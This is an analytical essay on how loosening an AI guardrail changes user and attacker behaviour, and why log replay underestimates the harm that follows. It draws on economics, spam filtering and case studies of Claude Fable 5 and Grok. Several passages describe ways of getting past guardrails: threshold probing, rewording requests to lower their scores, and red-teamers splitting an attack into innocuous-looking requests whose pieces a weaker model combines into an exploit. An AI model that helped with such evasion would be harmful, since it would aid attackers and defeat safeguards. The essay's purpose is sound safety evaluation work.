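The assistant's team can't have people read 12,000 answers a day, so it would probably use an AI grader. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. It would flag 216 of the 240 harmful answers and about 353 of the 11,760 harmless ones, for a total of about 569. If the team treated every flagged answer as harmful, its count would be more than twice the true number.

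The team can correct the total if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a set of answers that people have labelled. The correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the grader flags 4.74% of answers, so the true share is (4.74% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%), or 2%. That gives 240 a day again.

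The corrected figure is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, because harmful answers are rare. If the team estimated that rate from 1,000 harmless answers, chance alone would give a 95% interval of about 100 to 380 harmful answers a day. To narrow it, the team would need more human labels rather than more regenerated answers. The labels should come from the newly allowed band, because the harmless security questions that fooled the guardrail's classifier may also fool the grader. If they do, a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low for that band.

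False alarms can be far more common than 3%. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as graders of conversations with AI companions. They wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations, and GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26%. A grader that did as badly on the assistant's traffic would produce about 3,060 false alarms a day. Judging companion chats is a different task from judging hacking advice, but the range shows why a team can't assume that its grader is accurate.

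OpenAI's check after release doesn't detect this problem because it uses the same grader as the simulation. If the grader misses half the harmful answers in both the simulation and real traffic, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate. The median 1.5-fold error therefore describes how well the simulation predicts the grader's later labels. Some of OpenAI's graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they may become less accurate if future models reveal less of their reasoning.

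### Can a model play the user?

Deployment Simulation normally stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found that it didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. That result may not hold for an attack split over several messages. If the old rule blocked the third of eight planned messages, the last five aren't in the log, so the team needs someone to write them.

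Another language model can play the user, but it may react differently from a person. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this with WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A model was given each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. An AI judge then compared 1,777 of these messages with the real users' replies.

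Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, based on a GPT-6 model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Whether it pushed back depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After an endorsement, it pushed back 58% of the time if the judge considered the assistant's position wrong and 16% if the judge considered it correct. For real users, the figures were 12% and 7%. In one conversation, the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulator, which was supposed to play that user, corrected it.

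A guardrail team mainly needs to know how much users' behaviour changes when the assistant stops refusing. A simulator can match people's average behaviour and still get that change wrong. Huang found that simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the real difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements, but pushed back far too often, up to 50% of the time after a challenge. Showing the main simulator examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still didn't respond to challenges as they did. Huang concludes that researchers should test each simulator separately.

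The study is limited because AI judges did the labelling, and because the conversations with challenges differed from those with endorsements in topic and length. But other comparisons have found gaps between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, and more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real conversations scored 28.2% higher for naturalness than those from the best simulator.

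The assistant's team could run a similar check on requests that scored just below 0.5. The old rule allowed them, so the log contains the real users' next messages. If the simulator reproduced how often those users gave up, reworded a request or asked for the next step, the team would have some reason to use it for the newly allowed requests. But few of those users would be attackers, so the simulator could match most users and still be wrong about attackers.

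## How do users and attackers change once the rule is looser?

Loosening a guardrail can change who sends requests or what they send. This effect, called adaptation, doesn't appear in old logs, so even a replay that correctly counts 240 harmful requests a day in the newly allowed band would miss it. If traffic in the band triples and the harmful share doubles to 4%, the invented assistant will give 1,538 harmful answers a day instead of 338. Some changes cause hardly any adaptation, and for those, replay can be nearly accurate.

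### Four kinds of response

Some people who gave up on the assistant will come back. A network engineer who switched to a rival product after a week of refusals may return with a month of ordinary work. New people will arrive, some on a colleague's recommendation and others because they hear that the assistant now helps with tasks other products refuse. Attackers who already use it will rework their requests to fit the new boundary. Ordinary users may also change what they consider normal to ask, especially where they can see other people's requests, as in the surge of sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok.

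The old log helps with only some of these changes. Accounts that went quiet soon after a block are easy to find, so the team can count them and even ask their owners why they left. People who never signed up aren't in the log. It may contain an attacker's account, but not the attacker's future requests. Norms can also change so slowly that nobody connects the change with the rule.

Engineers who return once the rule is looser mostly add harmless requests. There are few attackers, but nearly all the requests they add are harmful. The old logs contain none of these new requests, so replaying them can underestimate both the benefit and the harm of a looser rule.

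### An old problem in economics and spam filtering

In the 1970s, economists judged proposed policies by simulating them in models fitted to past data, a method similar to log replay. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such simulations gave no useful information about what a new policy would do. People base their decisions partly on what they expect to happen, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the model describes.

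One of his examples is inflation. Suppliers produce more when their prices rise, because they can't immediately tell whether demand for their own product has grown or all prices are going up. So past data would show output rising with inflation. But if a government permanently raised inflation to get more output, suppliers would come to expect it, and output would be no higher than before. A guardrail's log has the same weakness, because the people who wrote the requests had learned to expect the old rule.

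Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied this problem in spam filtering in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), treating it as a game between a filter and a spammer. They trained a standard filter on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, and it missed 94 of the spam messages. They then simulated a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked and could add up to 20 words to each message. The same filter missed all 481 spam messages, while a filter designed to anticipate this spammer missed only 93.

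When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 messages and the other missed 164. Real spammers rarely know a filter this well, so these figures reflect an unusually capable opponent. The later *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives a fraud example in which criminals learn that one huge transaction attracts attention, so they make many smaller ones instead.

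*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to people who aren't criminals. Suppose a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and chooses its pupils by the number of books in their homes. Parents who find out can buy books that nobody will read. In the model, the school publishes its rule first, and each applicant then changes what the school measures if the change costs less than admission is worth to them.

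Suppose an attacker using the invented assistant can reword a request enough to lower its score by 0.1, but any further change would make the answer useless. Under the old threshold of 0.5, the attacker can get requests through that would otherwise have scored just under 0.6. Under the new threshold of 0.7, that limit rises to 0.8. A replay counts every request scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 as blocked under both rules, so it predicts no added harm from them.

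Harm can also increase even if the number of harmful requests answered stays the same. An attacker who waters down a request until it scores 0.49 gets past the old rule, but the answer is watered down too. The new rule lets the same attacker ask more directly and get a more useful answer. The replay misses this because it contains only the old wording, which both rules allow.

### Scoring the new rule on the old rule's traffic

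*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a general mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the old rule and θ′ the new one. D(θ) is the traffic that arrives under the old rule, and D(θ′) is the traffic that arrives under the new one. The loss ℓ(z; θ′) is the harm that results when the new rule handles request z. The true risk of the new rule is:

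PR(θ′) = average of ℓ(z; θ′) over the traffic D(θ′)

Replay estimates a different quantity:

DPR(θ, θ′) = average of ℓ(z; θ′) over the traffic D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues call the new rule's risk on the traffic it produces the performative risk, and its risk on the old rule's traffic the decoupled performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a deployed model can change both the mix of cases and the outcomes of cases that look the same. For example, a request to scan a range of network addresses might usually come from an administrator under the old rule, and more often from an intruder under the new one. The request's wording and score would be the same, but it would be more likely to cause harm.

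To limit the gap between the two risks, Perdomo and colleagues assume that a small change in the rule causes only a small change in traffic. They call traffic ε-sensitive if moving the rule by some distance shifts the traffic by at most ε times that distance. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use this to derive a bound:

|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ L × ε × ‖θ′ − θ‖

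Here ‖θ′ − θ‖ is how far the rule moves, and L is the most the loss can change when a request changes by one unit. If nobody responds to the rule, ε is zero and replay's only error is sampling noise. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that data from a single deployment would then be enough to evaluate every other rule. This assumes the loss can be calculated for every logged request, which a guardrail team can't do for blocked requests unless it regenerates the answers.

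*Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) concludes that the decoupled risk is a good proxy for the true risk as long as the two rules are close. For a guardrail, they may have to be extremely close.

### When the bound is useless

L may not be finite, because a tiny change in wording can turn a harmless request into a harmful one or move it across the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that the argument also works if change is measured as the share of traffic that changes. If each request counts as 0 or 1 harm, the error in the harm rate can't exceed that share.

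Suppose the team is confident that moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would change at most 1% of the assistant's traffic, or 10,000 requests a day. If a replay predicts 338 harmful answers a day, the actual number could be as high as 10,338. To limit the possible error to 100 a day, the team would have to know that at most 0.01% of traffic would change.

Smaller steps help less than we might expect. At the same sensitivity, moving the threshold by 0.01 could change 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests a day. The trend at the old threshold predicted 2.5 more harmful requests a day for that move, so the possible error is 200 times the predicted increase.

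The team also doesn't know the sensitivity in advance. Jagadeesan and colleagues say that it grows when people can easily manipulate what the system measures, and rewording a request takes almost no effort. To measure the sensitivity, the team would have to deploy different rules and compare the traffic, and replay is supposed to make such deployments unnecessary.

Sometimes no finite sensitivity exists, because a tiny change in the rule can change traffic abruptly. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example in which the outcome is always 1 if the rule's setting is below one half, and always 0 otherwise. Moving the setting from 0.499 to 0.5 changes every outcome. A guardrail might cause a similar jump if an attack needs eight steps and the old rule allows seven. Allowing one more step could make a product that was useless to attackers very attractive to them.

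The bound also leaves out traffic volume, because both risks are averages per request. If every kind of request doubled, neither average would change, but daily harm would double. A team that counts harmful answers per day has to forecast volume separately.

Updating the rule whenever new logs arrive may not solve the problem. In the toy example, the best setting for each round of data alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A guardrail team could get stuck in a similar cycle. A strict rule drives attackers away, the team loosens it because the logs look clean, and the attackers return until the team tightens it again.

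Perdomo and colleagues proved that a repeatedly updated rule converges if the loss function meets certain mathematical conditions and people respond weakly enough to each update. They also simulated loan applicants who could adjust three of ten recorded characteristics, such as their number of open credit lines. The bank's rule converged when applicants could change these only slightly, but kept oscillating when they could change them a lot.

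### Who bothers to try?

A simple model of entry shows how large the response could be. Suppose that each potential attacker makes one attempt, and only if the chance of success, p, times the value of success, v, exceeds the cost of trying, c:

p × v > c

Let the cost be 1, and suppose that a share 1/t of potential attackers value success at more than t, for any t of at least 1. Half of them value it at more than 2, for example, and 1% at more than 100. The new rule raises the chance that an attempt gets through from 5% to 25%. With 10,000 potential attackers, the results are:

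| | Old rule | New rule, according to replay | New rule, with entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Value that makes trying worthwhile | above 20 | not considered | above 4 |
| People who try | 500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| People who succeed | 25 | 125 | 625 |

Successes rise by a factor of 25, because each attempt is five times as likely to succeed and five times as many people find it worthwhile to try. Replay predicts only a fivefold rise because it applies the higher chance of success to the same 500 people.

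A looser rule may also let attackers spend less time rewording requests and lose fewer accounts. If that lowered the cost of an attempt to 0.5, the 5,000 people who valued success at more than 2 would try. Of these, 1,250 would succeed, 50 times as many as succeeded under the old rule.

The result depends heavily on how many people the old rule only narrowly deters from trying. If the share who value success at more than t were 1/t² instead of 1/t, the fivefold rise in the chance of success would multiply successes by 125. If it were 1/√t, the multiplier would be about 11. If everyone who wanted the answer valued it at more than 20, all of them would already be trying and replay would be right. The model shows how replay can fail, but estimating the size of the error would require data on how much people value the answers.

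Retries complicate the comparison. Suppose each attempt takes one unit of effort and people keep trying until they succeed. Under the old rule, success takes an average of 20 attempts, so the same 500 people find it worthwhile. Under the new rule, it takes an average of four attempts, and 2,500 people try. The total is about 10,000 attempts under either rule, but the number of people who succeed rises from 500 to 2,500.

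A team that applied the new 25% success rate to the 10,000 logged attempts would correctly predict 2,500 successes, but only by luck. If it grouped the attempts by person, it would find that all 500 people already succeed, so it would predict no increase. Grouping avoids counting one person's harm several times, but it still misses the 2,000 people who aren't in the logs because they never tried.

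The model also suggests that the logged requests in the newly allowed band include too few from well-informed attackers. Under a fixed threshold, the assistant never answers a request in this band, so people who know this won't send one. The 12,000 requests a day come from people who didn't know the assistant would block them, or were testing whether it would. Experienced attackers are more likely to know, and they might start sending such requests once the new rule takes effect.

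Exploration traffic only partly solves this. The 1% lottery accurately measures the harm in requests that people send when they have a 1% chance of an answer. In the entry model, that chance attracts only people who value success at more than 100, while a guaranteed answer would attract anyone who values it at more than 1. Multiplying the lottery's results by 100 corrects for the requests that the old rule blocked, but not for the people who sent no request because their chance of an answer was too low.

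### From 338 to 1,538

Suppose that after the change, requests in the assistant's newly allowed band grow from 12,000 to 36,000 a day, and the harmful share rises from 2% to 4%. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Source of requests in the band | Requests a day | Harmful requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic already in the old log | 12,000 | 240 |
| People who had given up | 12,000 | 120 |
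| New people | 8,000 | 400 |
| Ordinary users who ask for more | 3,400 | 80 |
| Attackers who rework requests that scored 0.7 or above | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 36,000 | 1,440 |

Adding the 98 harmful requests that the assistant already answers brings the daily total to 1,538. The replay includes only the first row, so it predicts 338. If traffic in the band tripled but the harmful share stayed at 2%, the total would be 818. If the share doubled to 4% but traffic stayed the same, the total would be 578.

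The reworked requests account for only 2.5% of the added traffic but half of the added harm. A team that watched total traffic after the change might notice thousands of returning customers and miss the 600 reworked requests.

Harmless answers in the band also increase, from the 11,760 a day that replay predicts to 34,560. Users therefore gain much more from the looser rule than replay suggests, but a larger share of the answers are harmful. Suppose the company will accept at most one harmful answer for every 49 harmless ones. On the replay's figures, the new rule just meets that limit. Once users and attackers adapt, there are only 24 harmless answers for each harmful one, so the company should reject the rule.

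### What happened near Facebook's deletion threshold

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is one of the few large studies of how people respond to an automatic rule. It covers 412 million public Facebook comments by adults in the United States over three months. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from the default view. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author.

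The researchers used a regression discontinuity design because comments just above and just below a threshold were very similar, but Facebook was much more likely to act on those above it. As a measure of rule-breaking, they then counted how often Facebook hid or deleted later comments.

First-time offenders whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 further hidden or deleted comments over the next week. Deletion reduced that by 0.12, or about half. It also reduced total comments by 4.6, from an average of 13. Over four weeks, the drop in total comments was no longer detectable, but deletion still reduced hidden or deleted comments by 0.19 per person. Deletion seems to have discouraged these users from breaking the rules without driving them away.

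We can read these results in reverse to see what a looser rule might do. Suppose Facebook raised the deletion threshold slightly, so that it hid 1,000 comments by first-time offenders that it would previously have deleted. A replay would count those 1,000 comments. The study suggests that the people who wrote them would also post about 117 more rule-breaking comments over the next week, and the old log would contain none of these extra comments.

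In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment also led other participants to post fewer rule-breaking comments later, by an average of 0.88 (95% interval 0.22 to 1.53). Leaving 1,000 such comments up could therefore lead other people to write several hundred more rule-breaking comments, and perhaps over a thousand. The researchers found no significant effect in longer threads.

These responses are much smaller than the sixfold increase in the invented assistant's band. However, the study measures how existing users reacted to a decision about a comment, not how many new people would join if the rule became looser. It also covers only comments near the existing thresholds, so a large change might not have a proportionate effect. And a private chat has no thread for other users to read, so norms would have to spread through shared prompts or public posts.

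### Why visible blocks help people probe a rule

People who see a block learn that their request crossed the boundary. In an idealised case, where a person could smoothly adjust a single score between 0 and 1, each attempt would halve the range in which the threshold might lie, and seven attempts would locate it to within 0.01. The score of a real request is much harder to control, and a company can suspend accounts that trigger too many blocks, but attackers can share what they learn.

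Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with both visible and hidden safeguards. The visible ones notified users when they blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology. For requests about developing advanced AI models, Fable 5 gave deliberately less effective answers without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this practice in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

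Researchers and developers protested, and Anthropic soon apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company explained why it had hidden the safeguard: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". It said that robust safeguards take time to build, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

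A hidden safeguard is harder to probe because an attacker may need expertise or a second source to tell whether the safeguard or an ordinary mistake caused a poor answer. Honest users have the same difficulty, and they can't report false positives they don't notice.

Hiding a rule may therefore slow adaptation and make replay more accurate for a while. But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Lucas argued that people learn of unannounced changes only gradually, which makes their response hard to predict, while forecasters have some hope of predicting the response to a rule that everyone understands. Announcing a looser guardrail may make people respond faster, but in ways the team can better predict.

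Probing also makes a wide safety margin more useful. Anthropic says that the margin helps protect against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak may reach only the requests in the margin and not the dangerous ones beyond it. If the company narrows the margin, the same technique could reach something harmful. A replay would show mostly harmless requests in the margin, which might make it look unnecessary.

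Anthropic said that a bypass reported by Amazon researchers in June 2026 was a borderline case of this kind. The bypass enabled Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, but several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. A team that later replayed old traffic to decide whether to relax this classifier would easily find those false positives, but it would miss the attempts that the classifier had discouraged, because they wouldn't be in the log.

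### When adaptation is small

The Facebook study also contains good evidence that some rules hardly affect behaviour. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or on other people in the thread. Among first-time offenders, the estimated effect was 0.007 more rule-breaking comments per person over the next week (95% interval −0.011 to 0.026). The sample included more than 700,000 people, so an effect as large as that of deletion would have been obvious. If Facebook had slightly raised the threshold for hiding comments, a replay probably wouldn't have missed much adaptation by existing users.

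Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that hiding might matter more at a different threshold. Visibility could partly explain the result, since deletion came with a warning, but the study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion.

Loosening a rule also adds little harm if attackers can already get past it. Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters with different penalties for blocking legitimate mail. Raising that penalty from 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing spam made the filter more lenient. When the spammer didn't adapt, the number of missed spam messages rose from 94 to 165. Against the simulated spammer who added words, both filters missed all 481 messages. Against the one who used synonyms, the number rose only from 408 to 414. A test on unaltered spam would have overstated the harm from loosening the filter.

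Most harmless users probably pay little attention to exactly what a guardrail blocks. Someone who uses an assistant mainly to write emails won't switch products because it now answers a few more security questions. OpenAI also made fairly good forecasts from public conversations that were years old, which suggests that replay can still work when ordinary traffic changes somewhat, though OpenAI didn't test a looser rule. A company can also keep most new people from taking advantage of the looser rule by limiting it to customers it has already vetted.

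Lucas accepted that changes in people's behaviour were only occasionally important for short-term forecasts. But he argued that forecasters couldn't safely ignore them even for the first few months, because some policies cause an immediate response. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, people may keep spending much as before, so the share of their after-tax income that they spend jumps at once. Announcing that an assistant now answers hacking questions could have a similarly quick effect, while an unannounced move from 0.5 to 0.51 might go unnoticed.

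Even if people respond slowly to a looser rule, the effects can add up. A team that measures only the first week after the change may miss people who haven't heard about it yet, as well as attackers who notice a partial rollout and wait until it ends.

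## What happened when AI companies loosened their guardrails?

Companies that loosen a guardrail usually publish the drop in blocked requests but seldom the increase in missed harm. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 and about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in September, but neither announcement gave a rate of missed harm. The clearest surge in harm came after the chatbot Grok gained an image-editing feature and produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Meta measured small increases in some harmful content after it relaxed moderation in 2025. OpenAI shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT before releasing it, so nobody could check the forecasts about it.

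### Why Fable 5 started with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and deliberately blocked almost every biology query. Its testing suggested that the model could give someone building a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. The company told Axios in June that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would improve them over time.

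Dangerous biology can look like ordinary research. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Someone planning an attack can describe a similar task as drug development, and a classifier may give the request a fairly low risk score.

The safety margin is meant to catch such requests. In biology, it covers requests just short of dual-use research, which could be used for good or harm. If the classifier made no mistakes, Anthropic could put the boundary exactly where dual-use research begins.

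A company can shrink the margin by moving the boundary, but this reduces protection against disguised requests. It can also train a more accurate classifier, which needs less margin for the same protection.

### The August biology update

Anthropic chose mainly to retrain the classifier. It rewrote the classifier's instructions to describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them before Anthropic produced new training data. Fable 5 could then explain lab results and symptoms or help a doctor with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5.

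Before the release, Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it did not report how often the classifier failed to trigger. The figure of an 85% reduction in biology fallbacks came from the company's own testing across its products.

Fable 5's logs could have contained little evidence about the requests that the update newly allowed. The US government imposed export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July 1. By August 7, when the company announced the update, the public had been able to use the model for only about 40 days. The old classifier had blocked nearly all biology requests during that time, so Fable 5 had answered almost none of them.

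The August post gave 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave it as the fall in blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks had concerned elementary questions and the other 100 had concerned research, removing 85% of the elementary ones alone would have cut the total by only 76.5%. Both descriptions can be right only if elementary questions made up nearly all the fallbacks, or if research fallbacks fell by a similar share.

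The case shows that a company can unblock many ordinary medical requests while keeping its formal ban on dual-use research. But neither post reports how many dangerous requests have got through since the update. Even a long period without an incident would be weak evidence of safety, because the harm in question is a biological weapon.

### The same fall in blocks from two different changes

A count of blocks can't distinguish a better classifier from a higher threshold. The invented assistant blocks 20,000 requests a day. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would cut that to 8,000, a fall of 60%. Suppose the team instead retrained the classifier and also ended up with 8,000 blocks. The retrained classifier allows 12,500 requests that the old one blocked, 40 of them harmful. It also blocks 500 that the old one allowed, ten of them harmful. If 10% of the requests scoring 0.7 or more are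 harmful, the results are:

| | Old rule | Threshold raised to 0.7 | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked a day | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked a day | 18,960 | 7,200 | 6,990 |
| Harmful requests answered a day | 98 | 338 | 128 |

Both teams could truthfully announce 60% fewer blocks and over 60% fewer false positives, even though one would have more than tripled the number of harmful answers and the other would have raised it by less than a third.

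Retraining is also harder to replay because it can block some new requests while allowing others, so a net fall of 12,000 blocks can involve 13,000 changed decisions. To find the requests that are newly allowed, a team has to compare the old and new rules request by request.

### What changed in cybersecurity in September

The September release of Fable 5.1 changed several things at once. The model was new and better at hacking. Anthropic also began letting anyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocked writing exploits and searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need to search compiled programs because they often lack the source code. The classifiers became more precise, but the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

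A company can widen the margin and still have fewer false positives if the classifier improves enough, or if the policy no longer covers some requests it used to block. The public figures don't separate these effects. Anthropic says that its newest cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", partly because of the new policy on vulnerabilities. Elsewhere in the announcement, it gives the figure as 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Under the old policy, the classifier was correct to block a request to search source code for vulnerabilities, so allowing that request reduces interventions without fixing a classifier error.

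The 60% cut also depends on the starting point, which was the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5. In July, Anthropic had added the classifier that stopped the bypass found by Amazon researchers but caused more false alarms in routine coding. Suppose Fable 5 interrupted 10 in every 1,000 sessions in June and 15 after the July change. A 60% cut from 15 leaves 6, which is 40% below the June level.

Anthropic used a form of replay to measure false positives. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. Replay suits this question well because blocking a harmless session is always a mistake, so the team doesn't need to know what the user would have done with the answer. The result could still be wrong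 if the language model misjudged sessions or if people bring different work to a stronger model.

### How Anthropic tested for missed harm

Anthropic used examples and simulated attackers to test for missed harm. One test in the system card measured recall, the share of known harmful examples that the classifiers flag. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, so it can't measure further improvement. The examples cover the kinds of harm the company already knows about, and recall on them may differ from recall on what real attackers send.

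A second test allowed for some adaptation. A language model without safety training played an attacker and tried to get Fable 5.1 to carry out tasks such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom. The attacker could call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times. It could see when the guardrail blocked a call, then rewind to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. An automatic check verified whether the attack had worked. Over eight runs against each model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

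This test gives the attacker the feedback a person probing a guardrail would get, which old logs can't provide for a rule no one has encountered yet. But the test starts with an attacker who has already decided to try, so it can't show how many more people would try under a looser rule.

Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one of them, finding and fixing a vulnerability, was allowed behaviour. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions led to an exploit, but only with the help of a weaker model, which combined the pieces in three of them.

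Those four sessions are a real example of harm that a replay would miss. The requests to Fable 5.1 did not include the target or the overall goal, and the policy allows each request on its own, so a grader reading them one at a time would probably mark them all harmless. The final step took place on a different model, so even a grader that read the whole conversation could have missed it. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results without help, in which case Fable 5.1 added little harm.

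Two more firms found even less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and couldn't produce anything usable as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics, and got useful answers on two of the dual-use topics and none of the harmful ones. Gray Swan's result can't be turned into a rate of harm among users, because the topics weren't a random sample of real attempts and real attackers may be more or less skilled than the automated one. Even with a random sample, no successes on 100 harmful topics would be consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three.

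When a guardrail lets a request through, the model itself may still refuse. In a separate test with the extra production safeguards off, the system card reports that the new model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests through the developer interface, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5, so the failure rate rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%. With the instructions that Anthropic gives the model on claude.ai, both versions scored about 99.5%. The test covers 16 policy areas and uses deliberately strict grading, so it doesn't measure hacking risk. The results do show why a forecast based on the old model's refusals could be wrong when a company replaces the model and the guardrail on the same day.

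### What Anthropic published after the release

The system card was released with the model, and its results on cyber safeguards come from tests, not from a count of harmful answers in live use. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective across many tasks on a highly capable model. This finding covers only the worst kind of failure, so many smaller failures could still occur.

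Measuring harm in live traffic may also have become harder. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting eligible business customers use the model with no data retention. The planned replacement stores data on the customer's systems, where the customer does any human review by default. This protects privacy, but some traffic may never be available for replay or for a central count of missed harm.

Anthropic loosened the safeguards again in the next version, Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The test covered claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, but not developers' own software, where attackers may find it easier to automate their requests. Anthropic says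 the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

If the cyber figures for both releases used comparable traffic, Fable 5.2 would block about 84% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5 did before September, because 40% of 40% is 16%. Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual loss of robustness. If a test can't reliably detect a fall of two percentage points in the share of attacks stopped, five releases in a row could each look as robust as the last while the share fell by ten points.

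Each missed request can also do more harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an exercise in which teams worked on difficult biology problems using Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The risk rises if each answer saves an attacker more time, even if the guardrail misses the same number of dangerous requests each month.

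A simple comparison of traffic before and after these releases would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced faster output and a price cut from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, the chunks of text the model reads. If hacking requests rose in November, the cause could be the looser guardrail, the lower price or the better model.

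### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, the social network X gave users a simple way to edit any picture on the site with Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. People soon began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and it posted many of the results publicly. The feature was new and had weak limits from the start, so this wasn't a case of a company relaxing an established rule on an existing product.

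The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had warned in August 2025 that xAI's image generator could easily become a tool for making fake nudes. The group foresaw this risk without any logs, by considering what the product allowed people to do. Old image requests would have contained little evidence of how people would use one-click editing of other people's photographs.

In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted on X. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the approximately 4.6 million images Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. About 65% of the sample were photorealistic sexualised images, which gives roughly 3 million in 11 days. About 100 images in the sample appeared to show children, which gives around 23,000.

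Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 images either way. For the images of children, it is about 20%, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" affects the totals far more. The New York Times used a narrower definition that covered only sexualised images of women, and estimated at least 1.8 million over nine days, or 41% of the images. Neither total is a count of victims, because one person can appear in many images and an image doesn't show whether its subject consented.

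Demand rose and fell within days. Peryton Intelligence, a company that tracks online hate, found that requests of this kind peaked on January 2 at almost 200,000. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and the following week announced further restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

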